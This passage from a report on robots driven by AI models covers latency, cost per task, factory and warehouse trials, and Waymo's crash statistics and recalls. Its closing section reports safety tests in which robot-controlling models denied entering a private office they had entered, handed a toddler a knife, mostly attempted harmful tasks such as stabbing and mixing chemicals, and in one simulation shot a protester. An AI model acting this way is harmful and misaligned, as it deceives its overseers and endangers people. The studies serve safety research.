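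Handing over the arm movements is harder. On RoboDojo, the joint team had Astra set intermediate goals for π0.5 to carry out, and the pair succeeded 5.83% of the time, no better than the 6.91% π0.5 achieved alone. When Astra reviewed and corrected each proposed movement, success rose to 23.61%, but the robot again had to wait for Astra. Having Astra review four movements at once cut token use by 63.5% without reducing success.

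*Next-Manip* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to decide when a step justifies waiting for Astra. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, classifies what the robot needs next from the scene. If the trained policy can handle the next step, it acts. If the step calls for reasoning or recovery from a mistake, Astra takes over. On 12 RoboDojo tasks, this system succeeded 59.58% of the time with an average of 28.8 calls to Astra per attempt. Astra on its own, with the same reference demonstration, succeeded 43.33% of the time and needed 76.7 calls. Choosing between the policy and Astra at random succeeded only 30.00% of the time, so the gain came from choosing well. The robot still has to wait for each call to Astra, and a slip while the trained policy is acting gets a quick response only if that policy can provide one.

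A slow model can write a fast program before the robot starts, as Astra did in the VICTR pilot. In Artificial Analysis's humanoid test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Code saved from practice may have helped with the timing, though we can't tell from the score alone. But such a program can respond only to events the model anticipated when writing it.

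A robot's makers can also use distillation, training a small network to copy a large one and running the small network on the robot's own computer, as Waymo does with its "students". This removes the wait for a remote server and most of the computation. Macesanu and colleagues suggest it as a next step for models like Astra. But the small network loses some of the large model's breadth, usually in the rare situations where the large model was most useful. The makers also have to repeat the process to benefit from a better frontier model, so they lose the main attraction of direct control.

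### Slow to finish or slow to react

Rivière and Denain say robots are 3 to 10 times slower than people but do not consider speed the main barrier to using them. One reason to agree is that a robot can work 24 hours a day instead of 8, so one that takes three times as long as a person gets the same amount done. One that takes ten times as long gets 30% as much done, which could still pay if the robot is cheap enough. Astra is far outside this range for now, since on RoboDojo it computed for at least 43 times as long as the robot was allowed to move.

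But being slow to finish a job is a different problem from being slow to react. A robot can spend two hours folding a basket of towels and still succeed, because the towels don't change while it computes. If it takes a second to detect that a cup is slipping, it will drop the cup, however much time it has for the job.

Extra time can help with the first kind of job. When the joint team gave Astra demonstrations and up to ten times the usual number of steps on RoboDojo, its success rate roughly tripled to 81.9%, because it could detect mistakes and try again. An average attempt then took more than three hours. The extra time did not help when a mistake could not be undone. In one attempt, a cup tipped over and spilled its liquid. Astra stood it up and kept pouring, but the task had already failed.

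Retrying is also less practical on real robots. A finger joint on one robot stalled under load during repeated grasps and reached 62°C, the stopping limit Astra had set. On another robot, an overheated torso ended both attempts at a flower-collecting task. A person had to stand by with an emergency stop throughout, so an hour-long attempt also took an hour of someone's time.

To also test reaction, the team built a simulated flat in which time continues while the model computes. In one episode, Astra was frying an egg and correctly decided to turn the burner off once the egg had set, but the decision took 8 seconds. By the time the burner was off, about 90 seconds had passed and the egg was charred. In another, a refrigerator door stayed open for nearly eight minutes while Astra moved fruit to the table. These are a few selected episodes, so they show how such failures happen but not how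 often.

Most of the delay with the egg came after the 8-second decision, as Astra went through the steps to turn off the burner. Many slow decisions can therefore add up to a slow reaction. A cook who knew it would take 90 seconds to reach the burner would start before the egg had set. Astra could in principle do the same, which might save the egg without faster computation. Planning ahead works less well for a slipping cup, because a slip gives no warning.

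A car that drives slowly takes longer to finish its trip, but a car moving at 30 metres per second that takes 8 seconds to make a decision travels 240 metres in that time. Waymo therefore leaves split-second reactions to its sensor network.

### Cost per finished task

Playground reports half an hour and $115 for each completed hard task, but those totals include about nine failed attempts per success. A single attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $11.50.

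cost per completed task = cost per attempt / success rate

Playground projects that if the pace of improvement since September continues for another year, the success rate will reach about 90%, and a completed task will take about 3 minutes and cost $12. At the slower pace of the previous two years, the success rate would reach about 25%, and each success would cost roughly $46. In both projections, all the savings come from failing less often, and the robot reacts no faster than it does now.

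In EBench, Astra also used more tokens when it failed, averaging 5.45 million per failed attempt and 1.84 million per successful one. This is because it resends the whole history of the attempt with every call and keeps trying until time runs out. Including the tokens used on failed attempts, each success took an average of 2.23 million tokens on short tasks and 20.6 million on long ones. At the joint team's rule of thumb of about $1 per million tokens, that is roughly $2 and $21 per success.

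### What faster models would allow

The time a model needs for one decision is roughly

delay = time to send and process the pictures + tokens generated / tokens per second

Suppose a command for two arms takes 60 tokens and the model first reasons for 500 tokens.

| Tokens per decision | At 100 tokens per second | At 1,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Command only (60) | 0.6 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
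| Reasoning and command (560) | 5.6 seconds | 0.56 seconds |

A speed of 1,000 tokens a second is realistic because specialised chips ran some open models faster than that in 2025. At that speed, a model that skips the reasoning could make about 17 decisions a second, not counting image processing and network delays. That would be fast enough to choose new paths for a car and nearly fast enough to catch a slipping cup. With the reasoning, it could make about two decisions a second, which might have been fast enough to save the egg but would be too slow to catch the cup.

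Skipping the reasoning may reduce accuracy, since Astra did better in Wu and colleagues' tests when it reasoned more. A model could answer quickly most of the time and reason only when something looks wrong. OpenAI already sells quick answers through its Decisions API, which Liu and colleagues used for their classifier. The API picks from a fixed set of options and is about ten times as fast as the interface they used for Astra. It can choose who should move the arm, but it does not output the movement.

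Even a model that generates 1,000 tokens a second would still be too slow to balance a humanoid, because at 1,000 Hz it could produce only one token per correction. As long as large models write their commands as text, a smaller controller will have to keep the robot upright.

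## How robots perform at work

By February 2026, most of the manual jobs that robots had done in laboratories had not become paid work. Rivière and Denain reviewed 14 tasks that month and placed each at one of five stages. At the "early research" stage, robots have shown only fragments of the task. At "significant limits", they can do parts of it under severe constraints. At "validated in lab", they can do most of it fairly reliably in a controlled setting. A pilot is a real deployment of limited scope. In production, robots do the job commercially and meet the industry's standards of quality and safety.

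| Task | Stage, February 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect pipes and seabeds underwater | Production | Several organisations have used such vehicles for years |
| Pick and place warehouse items | Production | Companies can design the warehouse around the robot |
| Deliver food | Pilot | Customers pay for it, but only in small zones of a few cities |
| Carry a person through a building | Pilot | Robot wheelchairs work at Narita airport, but no system does the whole job |
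| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | Figure's robot managed 95% for an hour, at a quarter of a worker's speed |
| Fold laundry | Validated in lab | Robots fold simple items well, but nobody sells the full range |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | It works in unfamiliar homes, often after several tries |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Robots can reach open ports but have not tried a cramped case |
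| Insert keys and other small objects | Significant limits | Robots are slow and have not shown they can handle new locks |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Robots have done parts of the job, never all of it |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits | No robot had removed a bag from an indoor bin or closed it |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Water lands on the leaves and the floor |
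| Cook simple meals | Early research | People still peel and cut the ingredients |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positions the planks and a person drives the screws |

A task's rating depends heavily on how broadly the survey defines it. The survey does not rate laundry as in production, even though DYNA Robotics sells towel folding, because its definition of laundry also covers trousers, sweaters and sheets.

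### Which ratings look out of date

Small-object insertion has probably changed most. In April, Generalist's GEN-1 averaged 99% on three jobs that included packing phones, and in July, Gemini Robotics 2 scored 89.6% on precise insertion. The roboticist behind the household challenges told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" robots with cameras and simple grippers, because he had expected inserting a key to require force sensing. But the survey requires keys or cards that the robot has not trained on, and none of these results clearly meets that condition.

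Gemini Robotics 2 has now tied a rubbish bag closed, but it succeeded in 44% of attempts, which is too unreliable to change the rating for the whole job. The survey also identifies adapting to new objects and places as the main bottleneck. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 reached 95% on new tasks after five demonstrations each, which weakens that finding for short tasks, though not yet for a whole recipe or a dressing table.

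The warehouse rating may be too high. It requires over 99% reliability, but Rivière and Denain base their reliability figure on interviews with roboticists, and Amazon has published a lower figure.

### Amazon's stowing robot

The survey's main example of warehouse picking is Vulcan, an Amazon robot arm that takes items from storage shelves and puts others away. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon's robot puts items away, though it does not use the name Vulcan. Amazon keeps its stock in fabric bookcases with elastic bands across the front of each bin, and people put items into these bins more than 14 billion times a year.

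One machine pulls the bands aside. An arm holds the item between two paddles with small conveyor belts on their inner faces. The arm slides a thin aluminium plank into the bin, pushes the contents to one side and runs the belts to feed the item into the gap. Force sensors help the software detect when the plank hits a wall or something jams.

Human annotators checked the results of 100,000 attempts by a robot to stow items in a working warehouse. The robot stowed the item correctly 85.9% of the time. In another 9.3% of attempts it could not fit the item in but kept hold of it, so only time was lost. The remaining 4.8% were defects that someone had to fix, mostly items that fell to the floor. The robot succeeded 91% of the time when it used space that was already free and 67% when it had to sweep things aside first.

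These results are from spring 2025, so the robot may have improved before the survey. Reliability can also mean avoiding damage, and 99.8% of attempts damaged nothing. Even so, Amazon was already expanding the robot's use when it was far from placing 99% of items correctly.

In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour each, against 243 for people working on the same floor. One person checks and loads items for three robots, so an hour of that person's work yields 672 stowed items. At the published defect rate, the three robots would also cause about 38 defects an hour. If each takes a minute to fix, the robots stow about 410 items per hour of human work, still well above 243. They would lose this advantage only if fixes took nearly three minutes on average. This calculation leaves out maintenance staff and the cost of the machines.

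### Towels and napkins

DYNA has the best evidence that a learned policy can work for long periods. According to Rivière and Denain, its DYNA-1 model folded more than 850 napkins in a continuous 24-hour run with no human intervention and a 99.4% success rate, or about five bad folds.

The robot reportedly works at roughly 60% of a person's speed. It folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one about every 100 seconds, so at that ratio a person would need about a minute per napkin. That seems slow for a laundry worker unless the fold is elaborate.

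DYNA then used the system at Monster Laundry to fold the 200,000 towels mentioned earlier. The acceptance rate was 99%, so roughly 2,000 were rejected. The conditions were favorable because towels are uniform and do not break, and someone can refold a towel if the robot gets it wrong.

### Brackets at Mercedes-Benz

Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes trials of Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot takes loose metal brackets from a bin and places them in containers in the order the production line needs them. One Google model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracks the workflow, and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moves the arms and hands. Together they succeeded 96% of the time.

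The trial is a proof of concept on lines that are in use. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) and 易 list what Google has not disclosed:

- how many attempts the robot made
- how long it ran without stopping
- how often a person had to take over
- how its pace compared with that of the workers or the line

The uncertainty in Google's 96% success rate depends on the number of attempts. If the figure comes from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%. If it comes from 480 in 500, the range is about 94% to 97%. A robot that a person rescues twice an hour could still score 96%, depending on how Google counts the rescues.

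All the companies involved have a commercial interest in the robots. Google and Apptronik are promoting their products, and Mercedes-Benz has agreed to invest a "low double-digit" number of millions in Apptronik, according to heise online's *Humanoid robots*.

Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that Apollo 2 improved markedly after only a few weeks of further training and lost little performance on the real line. If so, the pretrained model saved a lot of preparation. But Assembly Magazine's *Mercedes-Benz Deploys Humanoids at Berlin Assembly Plant* reports that Mercedes staff had been teaching earlier Apollo robots by teleoperation since at least 2025, so Apollo 2 may have benefited from that training.

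### How reliable a robot has to be

If Apollo 2 handles one bracket a minute and the 96% success rate applies to each bracket, it fails on about 19 of the 480 brackets in an eight-hour shift, or one every 25 minutes on average. The chance of a shift with no failures is about three in a billion.

O'Shei argues in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics* (2026) that a plant needs thousands of consecutive cycles without an unhandled error or a manual reset, because one dropped bracket can stop the station and hold up the line. Even a 50% chance of 1,000 successful cycles in a row requires a success rate of 99.93% per cycle.

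Jobs with several steps are harder still. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes finishes only about 60% of ten-step jobs. To finish 95% of them, it would need to succeed at each step 99.5% of the time.

Whether a given rate is good enough depends on what a failure costs. Let h be the time a person needs to do one part by hand, s the time people spend loading and watching the robot per part, f the working time lost to each failure, and p the success rate. The robot saves labour if

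s + (1 − p)f < h

which is the same as

p > 1 − (h − s)/f

In this example, h is 20 seconds. If the robot handles one part a minute and one person looks after twelve such robots, s is 5 seconds.

| Working time lost per failure | Success rate needed | Result at 96%, per shift of 480 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes for one person | 91.7% | saves about 1 hour |
| 10 minutes for one person | 97.5% | costs about 1.2 hours extra |
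| 3 minutes for a line of 20 people | 99.6% | costs about 17 hours extra |

The same 96% robot is useful in the first case and ruinous in the last. A factory can move towards the first case without a better robot, for example by letting its existing robot fill containers well ahead of the line.

Even a perfect success rate does not help if one person has to watch each robot. In this example, s would be 60 seconds, three times as long as doing the job by hand.

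A robot must also save enough labor to cover its purchase price. If labor costs $30 an hour, saving an hour per shift is worth about $30. Rivière and Denain price Figure's humanoid at $130,000, so it would need roughly 4,200 shifts to pay for itself, or nearly six years at two shifts a day. Even a perfect robot at this pace would save only two hours per shift. Speed therefore matters a lot to the owner of an expensive robot, though it matters less when the robot works unattended at night.

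### Humanoids and the people behind them

Several other humanoids have worked in factories and warehouses. Siemens reports that a wheeled humanoid called HMND 01 moved 60 crates an hour for more than eight hours a day during a two-week trial at its electronics plant in Erlangen, Germany. The robot autonomously put crates on a conveyor belt and then set them down for people to collect. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims they match human speed with 99% reliability. That would be impressive, because the connectors hang on cables that twist and sag.

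Agility Robotics' Digit has the largest publicly reported total of paid work. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* reported in April 2026 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes (storage boxes) for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract. This shows that a customer finds the robot worth paying for, but not how often people had to help it.

In homes and offices, it is harder to tell whether a robot is acting autonomously or being teleoperated. 1X sells its humanoid Neo for $20,000, or $500 a month. Rivière and Denain watched a video of Neo watering plants, and it did not appear to be acting autonomously. Loki Robotics ran wheeled cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in company buildings for more than six months. The company says many unusual situations required teleoperation.

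Whether software or a remote operator steers a robot makes a large difference when measuring autonomy and also changes the economics, even if the customer cares only that the floor is clean. A remote operator's time belongs in s or f, just as a supervisor's does, so a robot that needs one full-time operator saves no labour, though the operator may work from a place where wages are lower.

*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that robots fail at 88% of household tasks, a figure from Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of AI. This average depends on which tasks are included, and it predates the autumn's frontier models, though even those did badly at dishes and laundry in Artificial Analysis' simulated humanoid test.

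A home robot could pay for itself at a lower success rate than a factory robot, because a failed fold does not hold up 20 people. Rivière and Denain think there would be a large market for a $20,000 robot that folds laundry and cleans with better than 90% reliability. A professional cleaner in the United States costs about $175 a visit, so the robot's price equals about 114 weekly visits, or a little over two years of cleaning. Physical Intelligence has reported success rates of 95% on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Broken glasses and spills would matter more than bad folds, and a household has no technician on hand.

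### Pretrained or purpose-built

Most robots in production rely little on foundation models. Rivière and Denain say that warehouse picking, delivery and underwater inspection are simpler jobs in which purpose-built systems already work well. Amazon's stowing robot, for example, uses neural networks to estimate depth and outline objects, but engineers designed its movements by hand. A separate model, built from decision trees, predicts which stows will succeed, and using it raised the stowing rate by about 7%. This design is close to the combination of learning and "good old-fashioned engineering" that Goldberg recommends.

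Pretrained policies are more common in the harder jobs. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks, presumably including DYNA, used one. Apollo 2 runs on a VLA built on Gemini. So foundation models, or at least their training methods, are now used for paid work in commercial laundries and in trials at car plants.

This pattern makes warehouse deployments poor evidence of transfer, because most of them would probably exist even if nobody had trained a large language model. It does not show that pretraining makes robots less reliable, since purpose-built systems had a head start and companies began with the jobs that were easiest to engineer.

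Pretraining may do more to reduce the work of setting up a robot for a new job than to raise its success rate. Amazon built separate machines to store, turn and insert items and to open the bands, and its robot still does only one job. If Cardenas is right, Apollo 2 learned its job in a few weeks with general-purpose hands. No company has published a comparison that puts both kinds of robot on the same station and counts engineering hours as well as failures.

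Foundation models could also improve purpose-built robots. The gripper caused about 10% of the damage in Amazon's trial by crushing light boxes. The warehouse holds more than a million different products, and the robot has only approximate sizes and weights for them. Hudson and colleagues suggest that the robot could use information about an item from a language model to choose how hard to grip it.

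## How safety is proved

A factory can measure a robot's success rate in a single shift, because a robot that succeeds 96% of the time fails about every 25 minutes. Fatal car crashes are too rare to measure that quickly. Americans drive about 92 million miles for each death on their roads, so a million miles without a death is almost no evidence of a self-driving car's fatality rate, because even a dangerous driver would nearly always cover that distance without killing anyone.

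### How many miles without a death

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how many miles would be enough. Their benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose a self-driving car is exactly that dangerous, so that λ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is

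P(no deaths) = (1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

After a million miles this chance is still 99%, but as the miles add up, a clean record becomes harder to put down to luck. To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than the benchmark, we need so many miles that a car exactly as bad as the benchmark would have only a 5% chance, or one in 20, of a clean record:

e^(−λn) = 1/20

n = ln 20 / λ = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

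To show with 95% confidence that a rare event happens less often than a given rate, a test must run without one for as long as that rate would take, on average, to produce three. The number is three because ln 20 is almost exactly 3.

A fleet of 100 test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, the distance required to prove the cars safe if no one dies during the test. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release.

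Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles are close to the 275 million the formula requires, and the company has since passed 300 million. But the formula also requires that nobody died in those miles. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. The Waymo was not at fault, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault. That rate would produce about three deaths in 271 million miles, and a fleet no safer than average would have one or none about a fifth of the time.

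The national rate is also a poor comparison for Waymo, since it includes motorcycles, lorries, country roads and freeways. Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It has driven enough to support claims about injuries, which are much more common.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its cars with people as follows.

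1. It takes its own crashes from the reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Companies have to report even minor damage.
2. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense areas.
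4. It raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
5. It compares the number of crashed vehicles per million miles, whoever was at fault.

The last step should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers hit each other, both cars' miles are in the total. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting each crash once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

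| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | −82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcycle | 8 | 43 | −82% |

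The top row is based on only three Waymo crashes. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. The interval for all injury crashes is narrower, about 79% to 85%. Both intervals are far from zero, so luck can't explain the difference.

The results have also held up as the mileage grew. *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (Harvey, 2025) summarised a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, which found 85% fewer serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The apparent improvement from 85% to 95% for serious injuries could easily be chance, because the 85% figure depended on about two Waymo crashes.

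Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies widely by type of crash. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They were in 88 rear-end injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and include those where another driver hit the Waymo. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had 13, but that difference is too small to support a conclusion.

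### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo is evaluating its own product, which is reason enough for suspicion, but it publishes the crash reports, mileage and human benchmarks it used, so anyone can check the calculations. It has also published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. The most questionable adjustment is for unreported injuries. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters.

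A more serious objection is that "human drivers" includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. Waymo replies that these people are on the road, so replacing average driving with Waymo's would prevent injuries. That is a good answer for a city, but not for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo found that over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Having newer cars therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage, but the study does not separate out careful drivers.

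Empty seats can explain only a small part of the drop in injury crashes. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the seat, and airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

The human benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, though crashes are more common late at night, and the cities in the comparison get no appreciable snow. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records leave out untouched vehicles too. If a Waymo brakes for no good reason and two cars behind it swerve into each other, the Waymo isn't counted. This would favor Waymo in the comparison only if its cars cause such crashes more often than human drivers do, which we don't know.

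The biggest gap is freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison.

### Recalls and investigations

A car can break the rules many times without hitting anything, and its crash rate won't reflect those violations. Waymo's problems with regulators in 2026 have mostly involved violations of this kind.

The longest-running case concerns school buses, which American drivers must not pass while the red lights are flashing. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the school district in Austin documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. Recalls by companies like Waymo are usually software updates, and Waymo said this one had reached every affected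 car by 17 November.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the date Waymo said its corrected software was in place. Waymo mentioned no collisions in its recall filing. Separately, NHTSA has been investigating since January how a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

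The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that before California's ban, three Waymo cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo filed the two recalls on 19 November, days after the ban. One covers cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. The other covers places where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

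Rivers puts Waymo's recall at 4,488 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet, although another report gave 3,871. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 times that cars entered closed lanes. Waymo had no final fix when it filed, so it was keeping the cars off freeways. The company said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes.

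Eleven entries without a crash is a small number for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week. But a car in a closed lane may meet workers on foot, and a low crash rate so far is weak evidence of how often such encounters would cause harm. The second recall also raises doubts about whether general knowledge from a VLM will solve the rare cases, since Waymo's VLM is meant to help with scenes like police hand signals. As with the construction zones, the public reports don't show which part of the system failed.

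When a Waymo car encounters something unusual, it can contact a remote worker for more information about the scene. Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance was in line with industry practice and that its cars were properly autonomous. Calling the cars autonomous seems fair if they still do the driving. But their crash record reflects both the software and the remote staff, so a company that kept the software and halved the staff could not assume the same record. Remote help also works only if the car detects that it needs help, and mistaking a closed lane for an open one would not prompt it to request any.

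### Safety cases

Miles alone cannot show that a car is safe before it carries passengers, so developers write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Waymo aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". It divides the risk into separate hazards, sets a criterion for each, and checks every new version of the software against the criteria before release.

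For school buses, the argument might go like this:

- The car detects a school bus with its lights flashing, as shown by tests on recorded scenes in rain, glare and darkness.
- It stops in time, as shown by simulation and tests on a closed track.
- It stays stopped until the lights go off, as shown by the same tests.
- If any of this fails on the road, the company finds out and corrects it.

In the Austin case, the car stopped and then drove on, so the third claim failed. If NHTSA finds that the fix was inadequate, the fourth claim will have failed too. An average score for "handling school buses" would have hidden this, whereas a safety case shows which claim needs better evidence. A safety case can still be wrong, usually because nobody thought of a hazard.

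ISO 26262 covers dangers caused by faults, such as a failed brake. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera feeds a network that mistakes a closed lane for an open one. It asks developers to sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, to fix the known hazards, and to search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptably low. Nobody can count the hazards that remain unknown, so the best available sign is how often new ones turn up. Waymo was still filing recalls for new ones after more than 200 million miles.

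UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard specifically for autonomous products. It requires a safety case and lists the topics that the case has to address, but it sets no driving test or pass mark. It also calls for independent assessment, and for developers to keep looking, once the product is in use, for evidence that contradicts their argument. A report of a Waymo passing a school bus should therefore lead the company to reopen its case, however good the crash figures are.

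A safety argument is harder to write for one large network than for a chain of separate parts. Engineers can test each part of a modular car on its own, so they know where the evidence is weak. With a pure end-to-end network, they can test only the path it plans. Passing 10,000 scenes with cyclists is good evidence about similar scenes, but engineers cannot tell from the network's weights which scenes count as similar. Modular cars can still fail, though, when parts that each passed their own tests are combined.

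Waymo argues that its mixed design is easier to validate because the car checks each path against a list of objects. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 miles, and the checker misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in 100 million miles, and engineers can show this with far less driving than they would need to observe it. But the two may not fail independently. If the sensors miss a cyclist, she is missing from the list too, and the checker approves the path that hits her. The checker could also approve a path into a closed lane that the system has recorded as open.

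### After an update or in a new city

Waymo's total of 271 million miles combines many software releases, and the record of an old release can't establish with certainty how safe a new one is.

Waymo says it pools miles from different software releases because splitting them would leave too few for each release, and because researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' versions of features such as automatic braking. The pooled record is best read as evidence that the tests Waymo runs before each release have, on the whole, let through good software, though the school bus fix may be an exception.

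A larger fleet can show that a release is safe sooner. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three, a new release must drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it is safer than they are. Waymo was driving about 17 million miles a month in early 2026, so a release could pass this test in less than a month if the whole fleet used it. The same test for deaths, using the national death rate, would take about 16 months, and Waymo would have replaced the software by then.

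The safer a self-driving car is, the fewer miles it takes to prove it. By RAND's method, a car only 20% safer than average would need to drive about 5 billion miles to show a lower death rate, because a small difference is hard to tell from chance. Better models can therefore shorten the proof, but only by making the car much safer.

Waymo's results by city give some idea of how well the evidence travels.

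| City | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |

Human crash rates differ more than threefold between cities, while Waymo's stay between 0.52 and 0.86. Waymo's own rate therefore looks like a reasonable guide to how it would do in a sixth city with similar weather, but the percentage reduction doesn't, because it depends mostly on how local people drive and how often they report crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes, a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A driver no better than they are would have had none about 15% of the time. The table also gives no evidence of how the cars would do in a city with snow.

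### General models in robots

No robot that handles objects in homes has a record like this. There is no agreed human benchmark for bringing someone a cup of tea, and nobody publishes the equivalent of rider-only miles. Researchers instead put models in dangerous situations and watch what they do.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, first released in March 2025, tests models with questions about physical safety. The researchers turned hospital records of injuries into questions about whether an action is safe, and later added video and questions about a particular robot's limits, such as how much it can lift. The best result in the first tests was 84.3% agreement with people's judgments, and it required a written set of rules called a robot constitution. In 2026 the company also released a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

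Such tests measure a model's answers about what would be safe. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, published by Anthropic in December, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested whether good answers carry over into action. They gave the company's five latest generally available Claude models six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot.

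The models nearly always behaved well in text but did far worse with the robot. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these numbers don't estimate how often a robot would fail in a real home. The comparison between text and robot is still informative because the situations were the same. The researchers attribute the drop largely to the models' failure to understand their surroundings. That could explain the knife, since a model that doesn't recognize that the person is a toddler may treat the action as helpful. It explains the private office less well, because a model that suspects it went in and denies it has a problem with honesty as well as vision. Better vision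 might therefore fix the first failure but not the second.

Real robots can be just as compliant when someone asks for harm directly. In RoboHarm, a test that the group Robocurve published in September, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a robot policy called MolmoAct2 controlled real two-armed robots. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials across five hazardous tasks, 20 of them from one model on one task. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) describes tasks that included stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals. The doll task is weaker evidence than the chemical task because a model may have recognized that the target was only a doll.

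There is also some sign that newer models make better choices. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models controlled a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. The difference is real, but by the rule of three, 30 failure-free runs of a scene rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

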